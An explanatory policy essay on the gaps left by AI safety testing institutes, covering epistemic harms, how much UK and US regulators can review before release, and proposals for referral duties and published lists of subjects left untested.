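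A simple calculation shows how much false claims could matter in a biological attack. Suppose each person infected with a released pathogen infects 1.5 others on average, and anyone who follows health advice infects half as many. If 80 percent of people follow the advice, each case leads to 0.9 new ones, and an outbreak of 1,000 cases shrinks to about 350 after ten rounds of infection. If false claims reduce that share to 60 percent, each case leads to 1.05 new ones, and the outbreak grows to about 1,630. The pathogen is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who studies only whether an AI model can help make it will miss part of what determines the number of deaths.

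The evidence for the wider argument is limited. Seger and colleagues developed it in workshops on invented but plausible crises. Such workshops can show how a response might fail, but not how often. They also wrote before people began using chatbots as everyday sources of information. Seger returned to the subject in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026), in light of realistic fake content and falling trust in government and the news media.

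Even if the argument is right, a model-testing institute need not take on the whole problem. Seger and colleagues found that protecting epistemic security involves many fields and institutions. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, argues that no single agency or government can deal with threats to information. A testing institute could study what models contribute, while health agencies, broadcasters and schools handled the rest. The subject also falls within national security, since Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, now one of AISI's partners, collaborated on the 2020 work.

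### Whether other regulators fill the gap

Kyle's department said it would tackle bias by supporting regulators. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. These regulators and their American counterparts can deal with many of the harms that the testing institutes leave out, but usually only after people have started using a product.

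| Regulator | Relevant harms | Can it test a general-purpose model before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK, communications) | Illegal content online | No |
| ICO (UK, data protection) | Misuse of personal data, including in training | No |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (UK) | Unlawful discrimination | No |
| Competition and Markets Authority (UK) | Misleading claims and unfair contract terms | No |
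| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (UK) | Unsafe medical software | No, but software sold for a medical purpose must meet safety rules first |
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Deceptive or unfair business practices | No |
| Food and Drug Administration (US) | Unsafe medical software | No, but it reviews many medical devices before sale |
| Federal Communications Commission (US) | Illegal automated calls, including those with AI voices | No |

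A general chatbot can give patients a wrong drug dose without any of these bodies having reviewed it first. If its developer does not sell it for medical use, the medical regulators will probably not review it in advance. A consumer regulator could act if the developer had exaggerated its accuracy, but by then patients would have received the advice.

Regulators cover lawful political falsehoods even less. Ofcom has indicated that misinformation is outside its remit unless it amounts to a crime, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, which also notes that the position of chatbots is unclear. There are good reasons to keep a communications regulator from judging lawful speech, but if ministers do so, they cannot claim that other regulators already handle the subject.

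Existing regulators can still influence a product at launch. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority reported that the company had amended its terms to make them fairer. The authority worked with the ICO, Ofcom and the financial regulator, and all four issued statements. Their work on contracts and marketing was useful, but it did not require anyone to test what the agent would tell users.

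In February 2026, Ofcom, the ICO and the equality commission told the human rights committee that they preferred a coordinating body to a single powerful regulator. They have an obvious interest in keeping their responsibilities. But they also said new legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation, and a new regulator would need the same engineers they have trouble hiring.

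### The measurable parts of epistemic harm

Researchers can measure some epistemic harm, so the objection that nobody can is only partly correct. They already measure how much a conversation changes people's opinions and whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine. They could also measure whether AI narrows the range of views by giving several popular models the same 200 policy questions and counting the distinct arguments in their answers.

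Dependence takes longer to test. A hospital could randomly give half its junior doctors an AI assistant for six months, then ask all of them to diagnose the same cases without it. If the doctors who had used the assistant did worse, that would be evidence that the assistant had weakened their judgement. A developer might change the product in response to such a finding, but probably not in response to a general warning about critical thinking.

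No test of this kind can establish whether AI has made a country less able to agree on facts. Surveys can track whether people trust accurate news, but wars, scandals and politicians also affect that trust. A testing institute could therefore assess the effects of particular models and leave the study of long-term changes to university researchers. It should not treat a good result on its own tests as evidence that society is unharmed.

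### Three ways to divide the work

A single body with a wide remit would give people one place to complain and could notice patterns across sectors. If a model that invents sources misled a doctor, a lawyer and a journalist, three separate regulators might each treat their case as an isolated mistake. However, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a central regulator might apply the same rules to very different industries and lack specialist knowledge. In practice, it could also neglect false answers, because ministers will ask about a missed cyber-attack long before they ask about a slow decline in accuracy.

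The best evidence for this design would be a record of faults that harmed people in several sectors and that no regulator saw in full. The human rights committee wants the new body to keep a public repository of incidents. The government could set up the repository first and use it to find out how common such cases are.

Several narrow bodies with a duty to refer cases outside their remit would keep specialists in their own fields. For example, if AISI's testers were measuring a model's cyber skills and noticed that it invented drug doses, they would have to send their examples to the medicines regulator by a fixed deadline. The regulator would have to either agree to act or explain why it could not. If it replied that the model was not a medical product, the case would go to a minister, who would at least know that nobody was responsible for it.

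The House of Commons business committee has proposed another division of work, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would provide the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause dangerous training as well as block a release. This would let AISI remain a research body, although ministers could still leave epistemic harm off the list of risks.

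A company may give AISI less access for voluntary tests if it knows AISI will pass its findings to a regulator. In the United States, H.R. 9363 would remove that fear by stopping governments from using the testing centre's information to regulate the company, but referrals to a regulator would then achieve little. A duty to refer would therefore work best alongside a legal right of access. The case for this design would be stronger if regulators accepted most referrals and fixed the problems. If they kept returning the same kinds of case, the legislature would have good evidence that it needed to widen a body's remit.

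The smallest change would be for a narrow body to publish what it did not examine. Each evaluation would end with a list of the subjects the testers left out and why, such as a lack of access, time, legal authority or a reliable test. Testers might report that nobody had inspected a new model's training data or checked its medical answers. Hospitals would then know not to treat a good result on cyber tests as general approval, and university researchers would know which subjects still needed study.

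This kind of candour has partial precedents. In 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* supported regulation by sector but called on the government to name developers that did not submit their models for testing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued for a technical AISI without regulatory powers, and for a safety bill that the government would openly describe as narrow.

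The list of untested subjects would have to be general enough not to tell attackers which weapons tests the institute had skipped. Staff might copy the same paragraph into every report. The requirement to publish the list would need to be in a statute, because officials can stop voluntary publication, as the American centre's silence in 2026 shows. But the list would cost little to produce, and it would not require the institute to judge anyone's opinions. If other organisations began testing the omitted subjects within a year or two, a narrow institute might be enough. If the same subjects stayed on every list and people were being harmed, the case for a wider remit would be much stronger.
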